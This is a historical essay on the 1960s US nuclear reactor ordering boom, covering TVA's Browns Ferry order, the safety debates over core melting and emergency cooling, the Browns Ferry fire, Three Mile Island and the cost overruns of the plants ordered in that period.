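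In June 1969, Federal Power Commission records showed that 22 of the 53 nuclear units of 300 megawatts or more then on order were late, by an average of nine months. Only 14 of 113 fossil-fuel units were late, by an average of five months. This comparison does not isolate the effect of size, because the nuclear units also used a newer technology and needed AEC licenses.

A later government analysis, cited by Gillespie and colleagues, found that larger reactors would have been cheaper per kilowatt if they had taken no longer to build, but that the extra construction time made them more expensive. In 1976 Charles Komanoff, an energy analyst, found that large reactors ran at a smaller share of their capacity because equipment failed more often and was harder to repair. He concluded that above about 800 megawatts, the capital cost of each kilowatt-hour rose with size. Utilities and manufacturers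 replied that his sample was small and that the largest reactors were still in their shakedown period.

Buyers in 1966 had none of these results, but they knew, or could easily have found out, that nobody had yet run a reactor half as large as the ones on offer. General Electric also had a warning from its own early trouble with larger turbines.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority's order

The most influential order of the boom came from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency that produced electricity in a coal-mining region. It could buy coal at exceptionally low prices and was burning 27 million tons a year. If a reactor could produce cheaper electricity than coal there, other utilities could expect the same almost anywhere.

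TVA attributes its interest in nuclear power to the growing difficulties of relying on coal and to its forecasts of rising demand. Household electricity use in its region had doubled between 1950 and 1954 and again by 1960, and the agency expected another doubling by 1968. In 1967 it had about 18,000 megawatts of steam and hydroelectric capacity and planned to have more than 24,000 by 1972. Two very large units would suit a system growing that fast.

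In June 1966 TVA announced that it would build two 1,065-megawatt General Electric reactors at Browns Ferry, in northern Alabama. They were the most powerful boiling water reactors yet ordered, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TVA Prepares to Write Final Nuclear Chapters*, a history of the agency's program. TVA expected to start the first in 1970 and the second in 1971.

*Fortune* magazine reported that coal and nuclear power had competed for the contract on equal terms and that nuclear power had "won decisively". TVA estimated that the two reactors would cost $116 per kilowatt to build, or about $247 million in all, compared with $117 per kilowatt for a coal plant. It expected the total cost of electricity to be 0.24 cents per kilowatt-hour from the reactors and 0.29 cents from coal.

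Unusually, the reactors in TVA's comparison cost no more to build than a coal plant, so their whole advantage of 0.05 cents came from cheaper fuel and operation. The result depended on the $116 estimate, which was for a reactor about four times the size of any in commercial service.

How wrong could that estimate be before coal became cheaper? On the earlier assumptions of 12 percent a year and 7,000 hours, an extra construction cost of this size would cancel the advantage:

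$0.0005 × 7,000 hours ÷ 0.12 ≈ $29 per kilowatt

That is an overrun of 25 percent. But TVA, a federal agency with no shareholders to pay, must have used a lower annual charge, because at 12 percent the capital cost alone would come to 0.20 of the 0.24 cents. At 6 percent, the reactors could have cost an extra $58 per kilowatt, or 50 percent, before they lost their advantage. The estimate for the first unit eventually rose by $111 per kilowatt, although coal plants and coal also became more expensive.

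TVA's low cost per kilowatt-hour was a poor guide for private utilities, which paid more for capital. TVA's choice of nuclear power over coal was more informative, because it had no owners who would profit from a larger rate base.

Walker judges that TVA's order had a greater effect on the market than Oyster Creek, and that many analysts saw it as proof that nuclear power had arrived. Most of the orders announced in 1966 came after June, which is consistent with this view. But General Electric also ended its turnkey offer in June, and several other conditions had been growing more favorable to reactors for a year or more. The order dates alone are not enough to determine how many utilities bought because TVA had.

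TVA soon became less enthusiastic. In June 1967, a month after construction began at Browns Ferry, it decided to add a third reactor, but it ordered a large coal-fired station at the same time. It said the cost of nuclear electricity had risen by 15 percent in a year and that the choice between nuclear power and coal was now "about a standoff". A 15 percent increase would have raised the nuclear figure from 0.24 to about 0.28 cents, still slightly below the 1966 figure for coal. Either coal had become a little cheaper or TVA thought the remaining gap too small to matter. Frank Smith, a TVA board member, said in mid-1967 that nuclear power still had a clear but smaller advantage.

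Other vendors' customers faced higher prices too. *Resources* estimated that quoted equipment prices had risen by perhaps 30 percent since the Browns Ferry order. Utilities nevertheless ordered ten more reactors in 1967 than in 1966. Some had probably decided before prices rose, but it also seems that price was not their only consideration.

### Why other utilities bought

Growing demand for electricity was the most basic reason to order a power station. Utilities increased their spending on plant and equipment by 10 percent in 1964, 12 percent in 1965 and 20 percent in 1966, so reactor vendors were selling during a general investment boom. But growing demand does not explain why buyers moved away from coal. Reactors accounted for 17 percent of the generating capacity that utilities ordered in 1965, 36 percent in 1966 and 49 percent in 1967.

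Power pooling made large units more practical. In a pool, several utilities connected their systems, shared reserves and sometimes invested in plants together. If a company with 3,000 megawatts of capacity added a 1,000-megawatt reactor, an outage at the reactor would remove a quarter of the company's new total. In a pool with 15,000 megawatts of other capacity, the same outage would remove about 6 percent. The company could also sell surplus electricity to other members until its own demand grew. Pooling helped reactors in particular because they needed to be large to compete with coal.

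In November 1965, a failure in one part of an interconnected power system blacked out much of the northeastern United States, which gave utilities a strong argument for building more reserve capacity. That capacity did not have to be nuclear, and many utilities later bought gas turbines because they could install them quickly.

Coal prices and transport costs had begun to rise slowly, while buyers expected uranium to become cheaper. The government kept its uranium price at $8 a pound until 1970, but utilities were negotiating prices as low as $4.50 for later delivery. A utility that relied on coal or oil could also protect itself against shortages and price increases by adding a different fuel.

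Air pollution gave utilities another reason to consider reactors. The Clean Air Act of 1963 mainly paid for state and local research, but utilities could see that coal plants were an obvious target for later controls. Montgomery and Quirk note that the industry regarded nuclear power as a clean energy source that would be easier to site. This expectation was reasonable in 1966, though it did not last.

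The published turnkey prices shaped what buyers expected to pay, even when they had no fixed price themselves. In January 1967, the average estimate for reactors ordered in 1966 was $126 per kilowatt for turnkey plants and $122 for those without a fixed price. Some of the plants without a fixed price were larger, which should have lowered their cost per kilowatt. But their owners would have to pay for any overrun, and they had apparently added nothing for that risk to the turnkey price, at which vendors were losing money.

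In April 1967 Stephen Dunn, president of the National Coal Association, warned that General Electric's annual report showed coal was more competitive than turnkey prices implied. Utilities had reason to discount his view because he represented the industry that was losing the orders, but the report was public, and in it General Electric had acknowledged its losses. Alvin Weinberg, director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, was much more optimistic about nuclear power. He said in November 1966 that the reactors ordered that year would produce electricity for 25 percent less than coal.

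Buyers also had a wider choice of vendors. Babcock and Wilcox sold three reactors in 1966 and Combustion Engineering sold two, including its first commercial sale, to the Consumers Power Company in Michigan. Each sold five more in 1967, and together they won almost a third of that year's orders. Utilities already knew both companies, which had supplied them with boilers for many years. Neither appears on Mooz's list of turnkey sellers, so by then many buyers were willing to order a reactor from a vendor that had never offered a price guarantee.

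Official forecasts rose along with the orders. In 1962 the AEC expected the country to have 40,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 1980. It raised this to between 60,000 and 90,000 in 1964, then to between 80,000 and 110,000 in 1966. In May 1967 it predicted between 120,000 and 170,000. *Resources* observed that the top of each forecast tended to become the bottom of the next. The AEC was raising its forecasts largely because utilities had bought reactors, but a utility manager might take them as independent support for buying one. At the end of 1976, actual capacity was just under 40,000 megawatts.

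### The "great bandwagon market"

According to Walker, Philip Sporn described the rush in 1967 as the "great bandwagon market." The phrase implies that utilities were following one another.

Sporn's earlier doubts about the Oyster Creek price help explain why he would have found this worrying. If he was right, other utilities could not safely rely on Jersey Central's decision when making their own. As more of them did so, the decision would look more convincing, even though no one had learned more about what large reactors cost.

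Congress published Sporn's *Nuclear Power Economics* (1968), a report for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that covers 1962 through 1967. He later estimated that the quoted price of building a 1,100-megawatt reactor rose by 20 percent between 1967 and early 1969.

Montgomery and Quirk argue instead that utilities generally made sensible choices with the information available, and that the market responded to news about costs. Reports from San Onofre and Connecticut Yankee were encouraging, coal plants were becoming more expensive, and nuclear power had advantages beyond its expected price. In their view, some buyers may even have been right in hindsight, because later increases in coal costs partly offset the reactor overruns.

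The order statistics are compatible with utilities either copying TVA or responding independently to the same turnkey prices, coal prices and demand forecasts, since both would have produced orders at about the same time. Utilities judging independently could also have made the same mistake, because most depended on cost estimates from the same few vendors. Economists have built models to separate these cases, but using them requires knowing what each buyer knew and when.

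Records of individual decisions would be better evidence. Jersey Central's published comparison of a reactor with two coal plants shows that it did its own analysis, and TVA compared the costs of nuclear power and coal in its own region. But both were early buyers with large markets and may not have been typical. About half of the utilities that ever bought reactors bought only one, and only a tenth of those with nuclear plants acted as their own construction manager or architect-engineer. A utility buying only one reactor had less reason to develop its own expertise and more reason to rely on a vendor or follow larger utilities.

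The decline in orders after 1967 gives some support to Montgomery and Quirk. As costs and delays increased, orders fell from 31 to 16 and then to 8. By Resources' count, the nuclear share of new commitments fell from more than half in 1967 to about 15 percent in the first nine months of 1969. Buyers were evidently paying attention to costs by then, though this does not show that they had examined costs carefully in 1966. In August 1969, for example, with Oyster Creek still not in service, Jersey Central postponed its second reactor until 1976 and chose to build a 400-megawatt oil-fired plant first.

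## What was known about the safety of large reactors when they were ordered

The vendors priced large reactors by extrapolating from much smaller ones, and they had to design the safety systems the same way. In June 1966, the month TVA announced its Browns Ferry order, General Electric met the ACRS, the AEC's panel of outside experts. Members asked what would happen if the core of a large reactor melted. General Electric had no satisfactory answer, and neither did Westinghouse when asked the same question about one of its plants that summer. In 1967, utilities ordered 31 reactors.

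### Why a larger reactor was a different safety problem

Operators can stop fission within seconds by inserting control rods, which absorb neutrons, but they cannot stop the core from producing heat. The fragments of split uranium nuclei, called fission products, are radioactive and give off heat as they decay. At shutdown, this decay heat is about 7 percent of the core's earlier power, according to Walker. It falls to between 1 and 2 percent within about an hour, then declines more slowly.

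The percentage is about the same for every reactor, so the amount of heat depends on the reactor's size. The table starts from the heat a core produces at full power, which is roughly three times the electricity the plant delivers. The Browns Ferry figures assume the same ratio of heat to electricity as Oyster Creek.

| Reactor | Electrical capacity (MW) | Core heat at full power (MW) | Decay heat at shutdown (MW) |
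|---|---|---|---|
| Plant in the AEC's 1957 accident study | 100–200 | 500 | 35 |
| Oyster Creek | 515 | 1,600 | 112 |
| Browns Ferry, one unit | 1,065 | about 3,300 | about 230 |

Turning a kilogram of boiling water into steam takes about 2.26 megajoules. At the moment of shutdown, the smallest of these cores could therefore boil away about 15 liters of water a second, and the largest about 100.

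In normal operation, circulating water keeps the metal tubes that hold the fuel at about 600°F. If a large pipe breaks, most of that water can escape very quickly, which engineers call a loss-of-coolant accident. The plant then depends on its emergency core cooling system, a set of pumps, tanks and pipes that sprays or floods the core with water. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, an account sympathetic to the AEC's critics, says the system has about a minute to cover the fuel again.

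If cooling fails, the tubes that hold the fuel overheat. They are mostly zirconium, which reacts with hot steam. The reaction produces more heat, as well as hydrogen, which can explode. It also makes the tubes brittle. If they shatter, the core may collapse into a heap that water cannot cool. The fuel then melts, sinks to the bottom of the steel pressure vessel and may melt through it.

The last barrier is the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. Experts were confident that it would hold in the small early plants even if molten fuel escaped from the vessel, but they became less confident as reactors grew. A larger core produces more decay heat, and the vendors had not enlarged their containment buildings in proportion, although a building's ability to absorb heat and pressure depends partly on its volume. Molten fuel might also cause an explosion, or melt through the concrete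 floor into the ground, which engineers nicknamed the "China syndrome".

This changed how much protection the containment added. The chance of a large release of radioactivity is the product of three probabilities:

P(release) = P(coolant lost) × P(emergency cooling fails) × P(containment fails)

The second probability applies to accidents in which the coolant has already been lost, and the third to accidents in which the core has melted. Suppose, for illustration, that the three probabilities are 1 in 1,000 a year, 1 in 100 and 1 in 100. Multiplied together, they give one release in 10 million years of operation. If a melted core is certain to break the containment, the last probability becomes 1, and the rate rises to one in 100,000 years. The containment would still help in lesser accidents, but it would no longer protect the public from a melted core.

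A large core also contains more radioactive material. In 1964 the AEC asked scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory to update its 1957 study of a worst-case accident. They assumed a 1,000-megawatt plant, complete failure of the safety systems and a large hole in the containment. On those assumptions, radioactivity could spread over an area the size of Pennsylvania, and the damage would be 40 to 100 times worse than in the earlier study. One estimate of the deaths was as high as 45,000. The AEC did not publish the update.

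A consulting firm, the Planning Research Corporation, tried to estimate the chance of such a catastrophe. It had records covering 1,500 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). It was 95 percent certain that the chance was no more than 1 in 500 per reactor-year. A record of that length with no catastrophes gives this limit. If *p* is the chance per reactor-year, the probability of 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe is (1 − *p*)<sup>1,500</sup>, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 1 in 500.

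The firm believed the true risk was lower than 1 in 500 per reactor per year, but the operating record was too short to show it. At that risk, fifty reactors would have a catastrophe about once every ten years. The record was also a poor guide to the safety of the plants on order because it came from much smaller ones.

### The warning about pressure vessels

The first alarm about large reactors concerned the pressure vessel, whose steel walls were three to ten inches thick. Engineers had thought a major rupture was impossible, so they had designed no protection against one. But larger reactors needed thicker walls, and nobody was sure how steel would behave after years of exposure to radiation. Reactor vessels also did not receive the regular inspections that had kept ordinary boilers safe.

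In 1965 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) reviewed Dresden 2, a 715-megawatt turnkey plant southwest of Chicago that General Electric was to build for Commonwealth Edison. David Okrent, a physicist on the committee, pressed the company about what would happen if the reactor vessel broke. A representative replied that the containment could withstand a partial break but not a complete one.

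The committee thought a complete break very unlikely and approved the plant, partly because few people lived nearby. On November 24, 1965, it also wrote to Seaborg asking for better inspection and for designs that would limit the harm if a vessel broke.

The industry was indignant. A spokesman for Babcock and Wilcox, which made pressure vessels, said the possibility of a massive failure had been "reduced to zero". Another industry representative complained that companies always had to prove their case, while the committee could "just think, opine".

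The AEC's regulatory staff nevertheless acted on the request for better inspection, proposing detailed rules for making and testing vessels in August 1967. The engineering society responsible for the industry's code later adopted many of them. By July 1968 the ACRS was satisfied that vessels had become more reliable, although it saw less progress on designs that could survive a rupture. This is good evidence that the review system could correct a weakness, but the correction took almost three years, and utilities ordered 52 reactors in the two years after the letter.

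### The reviews of Dresden 3 and Indian Point 2

Dresden 3 was a copy of Dresden 2, and one ACRS member expected the committee to have "a very easy time" with it. Indian Point 2, a Westinghouse plant near New York City, was to be built beside an existing reactor a third of its size. Both reviews went smoothly until committee members asked about a melted core.

General Electric had no method of controlling molten fuel and relied on emergency cooling to keep the core from melting. It agreed to add a system for flooding the core at Dresden 2 and 3, in addition to the spray and injection systems it had already planned. Westinghouse offered two independent flooding systems at Indian Point 2. It also proposed a "core catcher", a water-cooled structure to catch and solidify fuel that melted through the vessel, but did not consider it a proven safeguard.

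The ACRS decided to approve both plants and to send the AEC a strong letter about core melting. Its draft, ready by mid-August 1966, called for more reliable emergency cooling and for reactors that could survive a melted core even if that cooling failed. The committee wanted research to bring both to an advanced state within two years.

On September 8 the AEC's commissioners asked the committee not to send the letter. They feared the public would misunderstand it, and Seaborg worried about its effect on the industry. He proposed a task force to study the problem first. Some members protested that they had approved the plants on the understanding that the letter would go out, but the committee agreed to hold it back. In October it sent a milder letter that put core melting and emergency cooling at the top of a list of research needs.

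By then the vendors knew of the problem. In November 1966 a General Electric representative complained to the AEC about the "recent escalation of safeguard requirements". Utilities with plants under review also knew something about it, because the AEC was asking them to improve their emergency cooling. But when a utility chose its first reactor that autumn, the ACRS had not said publicly that a large plant might fail to contain a melted core.

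### How the AEC came to rely on preventing a melt

William Ergen, a reactor safety expert at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, led the task force. Six of the other members came from industry and five from AEC-funded research institutions. The AEC wanted a report in about two months, but the task force took a year. Ergen warned in December 1966 that the group's makeup might make its report too optimistic. He and a minority of members later considered dissenting because they thought many of the conclusions rested on judgment instead of solid fact.

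The task force's October 1967 report was the first official public acknowledgment that a loss-of-coolant accident could break the containment. If emergency cooling failed, molten fuel might penetrate the containment within a few hours to a few days. The task force judged existing cooling systems reliable enough to prevent this but asked for more research. It recommended only a small effort on designs that could withstand a melted core.

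The AEC published the report as quietly as it could. It left the findings out of its press release and withdrew the report's catalog number, which made copies harder to find. The AEC's regulatory staff thought the task force was too confident, because existing tests did not adequately show that emergency cooling would work. In February 1968 the ACRS also told Seaborg it was disappointed that the report said so little about new designs.

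Walker finds no formal decision to rely on preventing a core melt rather than containing one. The policy developed gradually from the autumn of 1966, as the AEC approved plants whose containment might not survive a melt. The AEC had practical reasons for this. Engineers knew several ways to improve emergency cooling, but nobody had a proven design that could hold a melted core. Refusing all large plants until someone developed one would have stopped the industry, and not even the ACRS wanted that. But the policy made public safety depend on equipment that nobody had tested under realistic accident conditions.

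### The small-scale tests of 1970

In November and December 1970, the Idaho Nuclear Corporation, an AEC contractor, ran four tests of emergency cooling on a model called Semiscale. Its electrically heated core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. The researchers let the cooling water escape through a break in the piping, then injected emergency water.

About 90 percent of the emergency water never reached the core because high steam pressure in the vessel blocked it, and it flowed out through the same break. In February 1971 the company reported "little or no cooling by the emergency coolant".

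Besides being smaller than a power reactor, the model had only one loop of piping to carry water to and from the core, whereas a commercial plant had two to four. Water that missed the core in the model could only flow out through the break, but in a real plant some of it might have reached the core through an unbroken loop. The tests therefore did not show that emergency cooling would fail in a power reactor.

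The tests did show that the engineers' calculations were unreliable. Vendors and regulators used computer programs to predict how emergency cooling would perform, and the programs had not predicted this result. One scientist who worked on the tests said he was fairly sure that water would reach a real core, but that "we can't quantify the margin of safety we have". *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* also concludes that the failure cast doubt mainly on the computer programs, so the AEC's critics and its historian largely agree about what the tests showed.

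Vendors believed the fuel tubes would survive if they stayed below 2,700°F, but experiments at Oak Ridge showed significant embrittlement after two minutes at 2,500°F or 35 minutes at 1,950°F. Overheated tubes also swelled more than industry tests had suggested, which could block the flow of emergency water.

The AEC was poorly placed to follow up these results. The contractor had already taken the Semiscale model apart to build a better one and had no money to reassemble it. Eight of the twelve researchers on that work expected to lose their jobs. In June 1971 the AEC also stopped paying for the Oak Ridge fuel experiments. William Cottrell, who ran the laboratory's safety research, protested that "no one really knows what will happen" to a core in a loss-of-coolant accident.

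### The interim criteria and the hearings

The AEC tried to keep the test results private while a task force studied them, but *The Washington Post* reported them on its front page on May 26, 1971. On June 19, before the task force had finished, the AEC announced interim criteria for emergency cooling, and issued them ten days later. Each plant's owner had to show by calculation that the fuel tubes would stay below 2,300°F and that no more than 1 percent of the metal would react with water or steam. The owner also had to assume that all the emergency water injected while the reactor was losing its coolant would escape, as it had in the tests.

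*Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* calls the criteria "remarkably convenient" for the industry, since every plant then running or awaiting a license could meet them. Some plants would still have to make modest cuts in power, which Walker reports were estimated at 7 or 8 percent at two reactors in Florida and 2 percent at Indian Point 2. He concludes that the AEC acted so quickly mainly for political reasons.

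The criteria did not end doubts about emergency cooling. In July 1971 the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1969, argued that emergency cooling was "likely to fail" in an accident. It calculated that a release in bad weather could kill people up to 75 miles downwind. The Semiscale results did not justify such a confident prediction of failure, but the group's criticism of the computer programs was better supported. In December a licensing board declined to approve operation of Indian Point 2 because it did not have enough information about emergency cooling.

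The AEC opened a public hearing on the criteria in Bethesda, Maryland, in January 1972, and it continued into 1973. Daniel Ford, a young economist who had organized much of the scientists' case, testified that August. He said he was surprised by how many of the AEC's own experts at Oak Ridge and in Idaho largely agreed with his group. Ford had reason to present them as allies, but Cottrell had already sent the AEC his staff's doubts about the temperature limit and other parts of the criteria.

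In December 1973 the AEC adopted permanent criteria, which lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F and tightened the rules for the calculations. The AEC thus conceded part of the critics' case, but it did not accept their demand to stop licensing new plants.

### The large test reactor

The AEC had long planned a more realistic experiment, the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT). Researchers in Idaho would build a small working reactor, producing 50 megawatts of heat, and drain its cooling water.

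The schedule slipped repeatedly. In 1963 the AEC hoped to have the reactor ready by 1965. By mid-1965 it expected the main test no earlier than April 1969, and by September 1967 it had put off the first tests with a nuclear core until 1971. In early 1970 the estimate was late 1974. Researchers carried out the first such test in December 1978.

Part of the delay came from a sensible change of plan. Researchers had first intended to let the core melt without intervening, but in 1967 the AEC decided to test emergency cooling instead. The reactor had to be redesigned, and construction nearly stopped for two years. The contractor's poor management and the AEC's strict manufacturing standards added to the delay.

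Safety research was also short of money. The AEC gave priority to the breeder reactor, an advanced design that makes more fuel than it uses. Its annual spending on safety research for light water reactors fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. The later figure was less than a tenth of what TVA had expected to pay for two reactors at Browns Ferry.

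The table lists the main findings and rules alongside the number of reactors that utilities had ordered since the start of 1963. Ranges run from the total at the end of the previous year to the total at the end of that year. The count stops at the end of 1969, so later figures are minimums.

| Event | Date | Reactors ordered by then |
|---|---|---|
| ACRS letter on pressure vessels | November 1965 | 4–11 |
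| ACRS draft letter on core melting | August 1966 | 11–32 |
| Task force report on emergency cooling | October 1967 | 32–63 |
| Semiscale tests | November–December 1970 | at least 87 |
| General design criteria | February 1971 | at least 87 |
| Interim cooling criteria | June 1971 | at least 87 |
| Permanent cooling criteria | December 1973 | at least 87 |
| First LOFT test with a nuclear core | December 1978 | at least 87 |

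### Did vendors cut safety equipment?

Three complaints about the boom are easy to confuse: that vendors left out safety equipment, that utilities ordered reactors before research had caught up, and that they ordered them faster than the AEC could review them.

The evidence that vendors left out equipment is weak. The closest example is the containment buildings, which did not grow in proportion to the reactors, but Walker does not say that vendors kept them small to save money. General Electric's plants also used a pool of water to reduce the pressure after an accident, so they did not rely only on the size of the building.

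Emergency cooling improved during the boom. Some of the older plants had almost none, while those the AEC approved in 1966 had several systems. But the vendors added some of this equipment only because the ACRS pressed them. Jim Young, then head of General Electric's nuclear business, suggested to Seaborg that better accident prevention might allow "compensating adjustments" in the equipment for limiting an accident's effects, which apparently meant trimming some of it. Clifford Beck, the AEC's deputy director of regulation, advised against this.

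Poor workmanship is better documented. In September 1967, workers testing the pressure vessel at Oyster Creek found a leak. Inspectors then discovered cracks in 123 of the 137 short tubes that held the control rod housings, and faulty welds on all 137. These flaws were unlikely to cause a serious accident, but they showed that nobody had properly checked the work.

The fixed price at Oyster Creek may have encouraged poor work, but it does not by itself explain the defects there, because similar ones appeared at Nine Mile Point, in New York State, which General Electric had not sold on turnkey terms.

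### Did orders outrun research and review?

The dates strongly support the complaint about research. Utilities placed almost all of their 1966 and 1967 orders before the task force reported, and all of them before the Semiscale tests.

In 1956 C. Rogers McCullough, then chairman of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, told Congress that deciding whether a hazard was low enough was "a matter of competent judgment", according to Walker and Wellock. By April 1965, before the great rush of orders began, he was warning that basic understanding had not kept pace with the design and size of reactors.

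In February 1968, representatives of the reactor vendors told the AEC that their designs were safe enough without major new research, which they thought would mainly confirm that they had been cautious. They had an obvious interest in saying so. They also resisted paying for more of the research themselves, arguing that the AEC had raised the questions and should find the answers.

There is also good evidence that orders grew faster than the AEC's regulatory staff. Peter Morris, the head of its reactor licensing division, said in November 1966 that his people were "swamped". The whole regulatory staff grew by only 59 percent between 1964 and 1971. Walker adds that other parts of the AEC saw some advantage in keeping it small and overworked, because zealous regulators might interfere with their programs. In July 1965 a review panel drawn largely from the industry had urged the AEC to cut the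 time needed for a construction permit from at least a year to about six months.

The effect of the staff shortage on safety is less certain. The ACRS raised the core-melt question, so overworked reviewers did not miss it, but the regulatory staff considered it less urgent. The staff preferred to protect the public by keeping reactors away from cities, and was also under pressure not to disrupt the boom with long reviews.

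The shortage mattered more in inspection. In early 1967 the AEC's inspection division had only 26 reactor specialists, who mostly made spot checks. Plant workers discovered the leak at Oyster Creek. In 1969 a pipe manufacturer told the AEC that the same plant had substandard pipes and secondhand valves falsely certified as new. Inspectors confirmed much of this only after the manufacturer reported it.

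### The case that the public was protected

Utilities that ordered reactors still needed AEC licenses to build and run them, and the AEC used its licensing power. Its staff opposed the Bodega Bay plant because of the earthquake risk. The AEC held up the license for Oyster Creek until General Electric had repaired the welds, replaced the suspect valves and tested the pipes, even though Jersey Central was short of electricity.

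Slow construction also left time to learn, and many of the plants ordered during the boom started up under the interim or permanent criteria for emergency cooling. Walker concludes that the open questions about emergency cooling eventually proved solvable.

Later experiments support him and suggest that the AEC was right to think its rules left a wide margin. When researchers drained the LOFT reactor, emergency water reached the core, and the fuel stayed far below the AEC's temperature limit. By 1988 the government had enough evidence of this kind to let plant owners replace some of the cautious assumptions of 1973 with more realistic ones.

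This is a strong defense of the plants' emergency cooling but a weaker defense of ordering so many plants so early, because buyers in 1966 could not have known about the good results of 1978. Construction also limited what the AEC could reasonably demand. It could ask for larger pumps or lower power in a half-built plant, but a containment able to hold a melted core would have required a different building. The power to refuse a permit was also less useful in 1966 because the regulators did not yet know which questions to ask.

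### The Browns Ferry fire and Three Mile Island

Two serious accidents occurred at plants ordered during the rush, and neither began with a broken pipe, which had been the main focus of the research.

On March 22, 1975, a worker at Browns Ferry used a candle to look for air leaks around electrical cables and set fire to the sealing material. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables. It disabled the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor, which had been running at full power. Operators used pumps intended for other purposes to keep the core covered with water. The fuel was undamaged, and no significant radioactivity escaped.

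Browns Ferry had several emergency cooling systems so that the plant would stay safe if one failed, but a single fire disabled them together. The AEC had known this kind of failure was possible. When it issued its general design criteria in February 1971, it said it had not yet developed a requirement to address failures that could disable duplicated systems. By then the plant had been under construction for almost four years.

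The accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, was worse. The plant's second reactor, a Babcock and Wilcox design ordered in 1967, entered commercial service in December 1978, the same month as the first LOFT test with a nuclear core. On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water began to escape. The emergency cooling system started automatically, but the operators misunderstood their instruments and reduced its flow. About half the core melted. Some molten fuel reached the bottom of the pressure vessel, but neither the vessel nor the containment gave way, and little radioactivity escaped.

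Three Mile Island is the best evidence against the worst fears of 1966, because it showed that a melted core in a large reactor does not inevitably break through the containment, or even the vessel. But operators restored the flow of water before the fuel could melt through the vessel, so the accident does not show what would have happened without any cooling.

In 1967 Theodore Rockwell, who led an industry group reviewing the AEC's research, complained that the research concentrated on improbable accidents, such as the sudden and complete rupture of the largest pipe, and neglected realistic ones. The accident at Three Mile Island also gave this complaint some support, because it involved a stuck valve, which was a realistic failure. But Rockwell's colleagues had used his argument to say that little new research was necessary, and the accident suggested that they were wrong.

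Neither accident proves that reactors had grown too fast. A candle or a stuck valve could have caused trouble in a small plant too, although a small core would have produced less decay heat. The pace of ordering mattered more afterward, because owners had to apply the lessons of both accidents to the around seventy reactors operating in the United States by 1979 and to many others already under construction.

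## What the ordered plants finally cost, and the dispute over why

The AEC applied many of its new safety rules to plants that utilities had already started to build, and changing a half-built plant is expensive. People still argue about how much of the final cost those changes explain. Nobody disputes that the plants cost far more than their buyers expected. Montgomery and Quirk compared the first estimates for each year's orders with the average cost of the plants completed by January 1977:

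| Year of order | Average first estimate ($ per kW) | Average cost of completed plants ($ per kW) | Cost ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 120 | 240 | 2.0 |
| 1966 | 125 | 240 | 1.9 |
| 1967 | 150 | 365 | 2.4 |
| 1968 | 155 | 460 | 3.0 |

### How much inflation explains

Utilities had not expected the inflation of the late 1960s and 1970s, so some of the overrun came from rising prices in general. For the 1967 orders it is possible to estimate how much. The general price index stood at 79.0 in 1967, 100 in 1972 and 133.8 in 1976. Builders spent the money over several years, and 1972 is a reasonable midpoint. At that year's prices, the first estimate becomes:

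$150 × 100 ÷ 79.0 ≈ $190 per kilowatt

General inflation therefore explains about $40 of the $215 overrun, or a little under a fifth. Even if builders had paid for everything in 1976, the last possible year, the estimate would have risen only to $254, and inflation would explain less than half.

Construction prices rose faster than prices in general, and interest rates rose too. Montgomery and Quirk estimate that these two trends alone would have raised the cost of a reactor by about 60 percent between 1972 and 1976. The actual increase was 136 percent.

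The AEC's estimates were also climbing. Its first study, based on March 1967 prices, put a 1,000-megawatt plant at about $135 per kilowatt, but it assumed no inflation and underestimated the materials. The AEC raised its estimate to $250 in June 1969 and $350 in January 1971. Utilities adjusted more slowly and expected the plants they ordered in 1971 to cost about $300 per kilowatt.

### Problems with the cost figures

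Utilities' reported costs for the turnkey plants leave out the vendors' losses, so Montgomery and Quirk used the AEC's modeled costs instead. Nine of the 28 reactors ordered in 1965 and 1966 were turnkey plants, so some of the uncertainty in the estimates of vendors' losses carries over into the average costs for those years.

The averages also leave out the plants that took longest, which tended to be the most expensive. Three Mile Island 2, ordered in 1967, was first estimated at $133 per kilowatt. By April 1976 the estimate was $696, but the plant was unfinished, so it is not included in the $365 average for 1967 orders. Estimates for the unfinished plants ordered that year averaged $539 by then.

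Figures for single plants can be misleading too. The Federal Power Commission listed Surry 1, in Virginia, at $173 per kilowatt, while the AEC listed it at $319. For Surry 2, the AEC had the lower figure. The agencies agreed that the pair cost about $400 million, so they evidently divided the total differently.

### What the statistical studies found

The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986) covers 75 plants that utilities began building between 1966 and 1977 and expected to have in service by the end of 1986. It excludes interest by calculating each plant's overnight cost, which is what the plant would have cost if it had been built in one night. It also adjusts for inflation by stating all the figures in 1982 prices, so the differences between them mostly reflect how much labor, material and equipment each plant needed.

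| Construction began | Plants | Overnight cost estimated at start ($ per kW) | Final overnight cost ($ per kW) | Estimated months | Actual months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | 298 | 623 | 52 | 91 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | 361 | 1,062 | 55 | 107 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | 404 | 1,407 | 59 | 132 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | 594 | 1,891 | 65 | 131 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | 615 | 2,346 | 68 | 132 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | 794 | 2,132 | 74 | 112 |

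Most of the plants ordered in the rush of 1966 and 1967 belong in the first two rows. They cost two to three times their first estimates, even with inflation and interest removed. Utilities still underestimated costs late in construction. When the plants begun in 1968 and 1969 were 90 percent complete, their owners expected them to cost an average of $877 per kilowatt, but the final average was $1,062.

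With financing included, the real cost rose from about $700 per kilowatt for the earliest group to about $3,100 for plants begun in 1974 and 1975. Three-quarters of that increase came from the use of more labor, materials and equipment, and the remaining quarter from interest and other costs related to time.

The improvement in the last row may not be real. The sample includes a plant begun in 1976 or 1977 only if its owner expected to finish it within about ten years, so the slowest plants of that period are missing.

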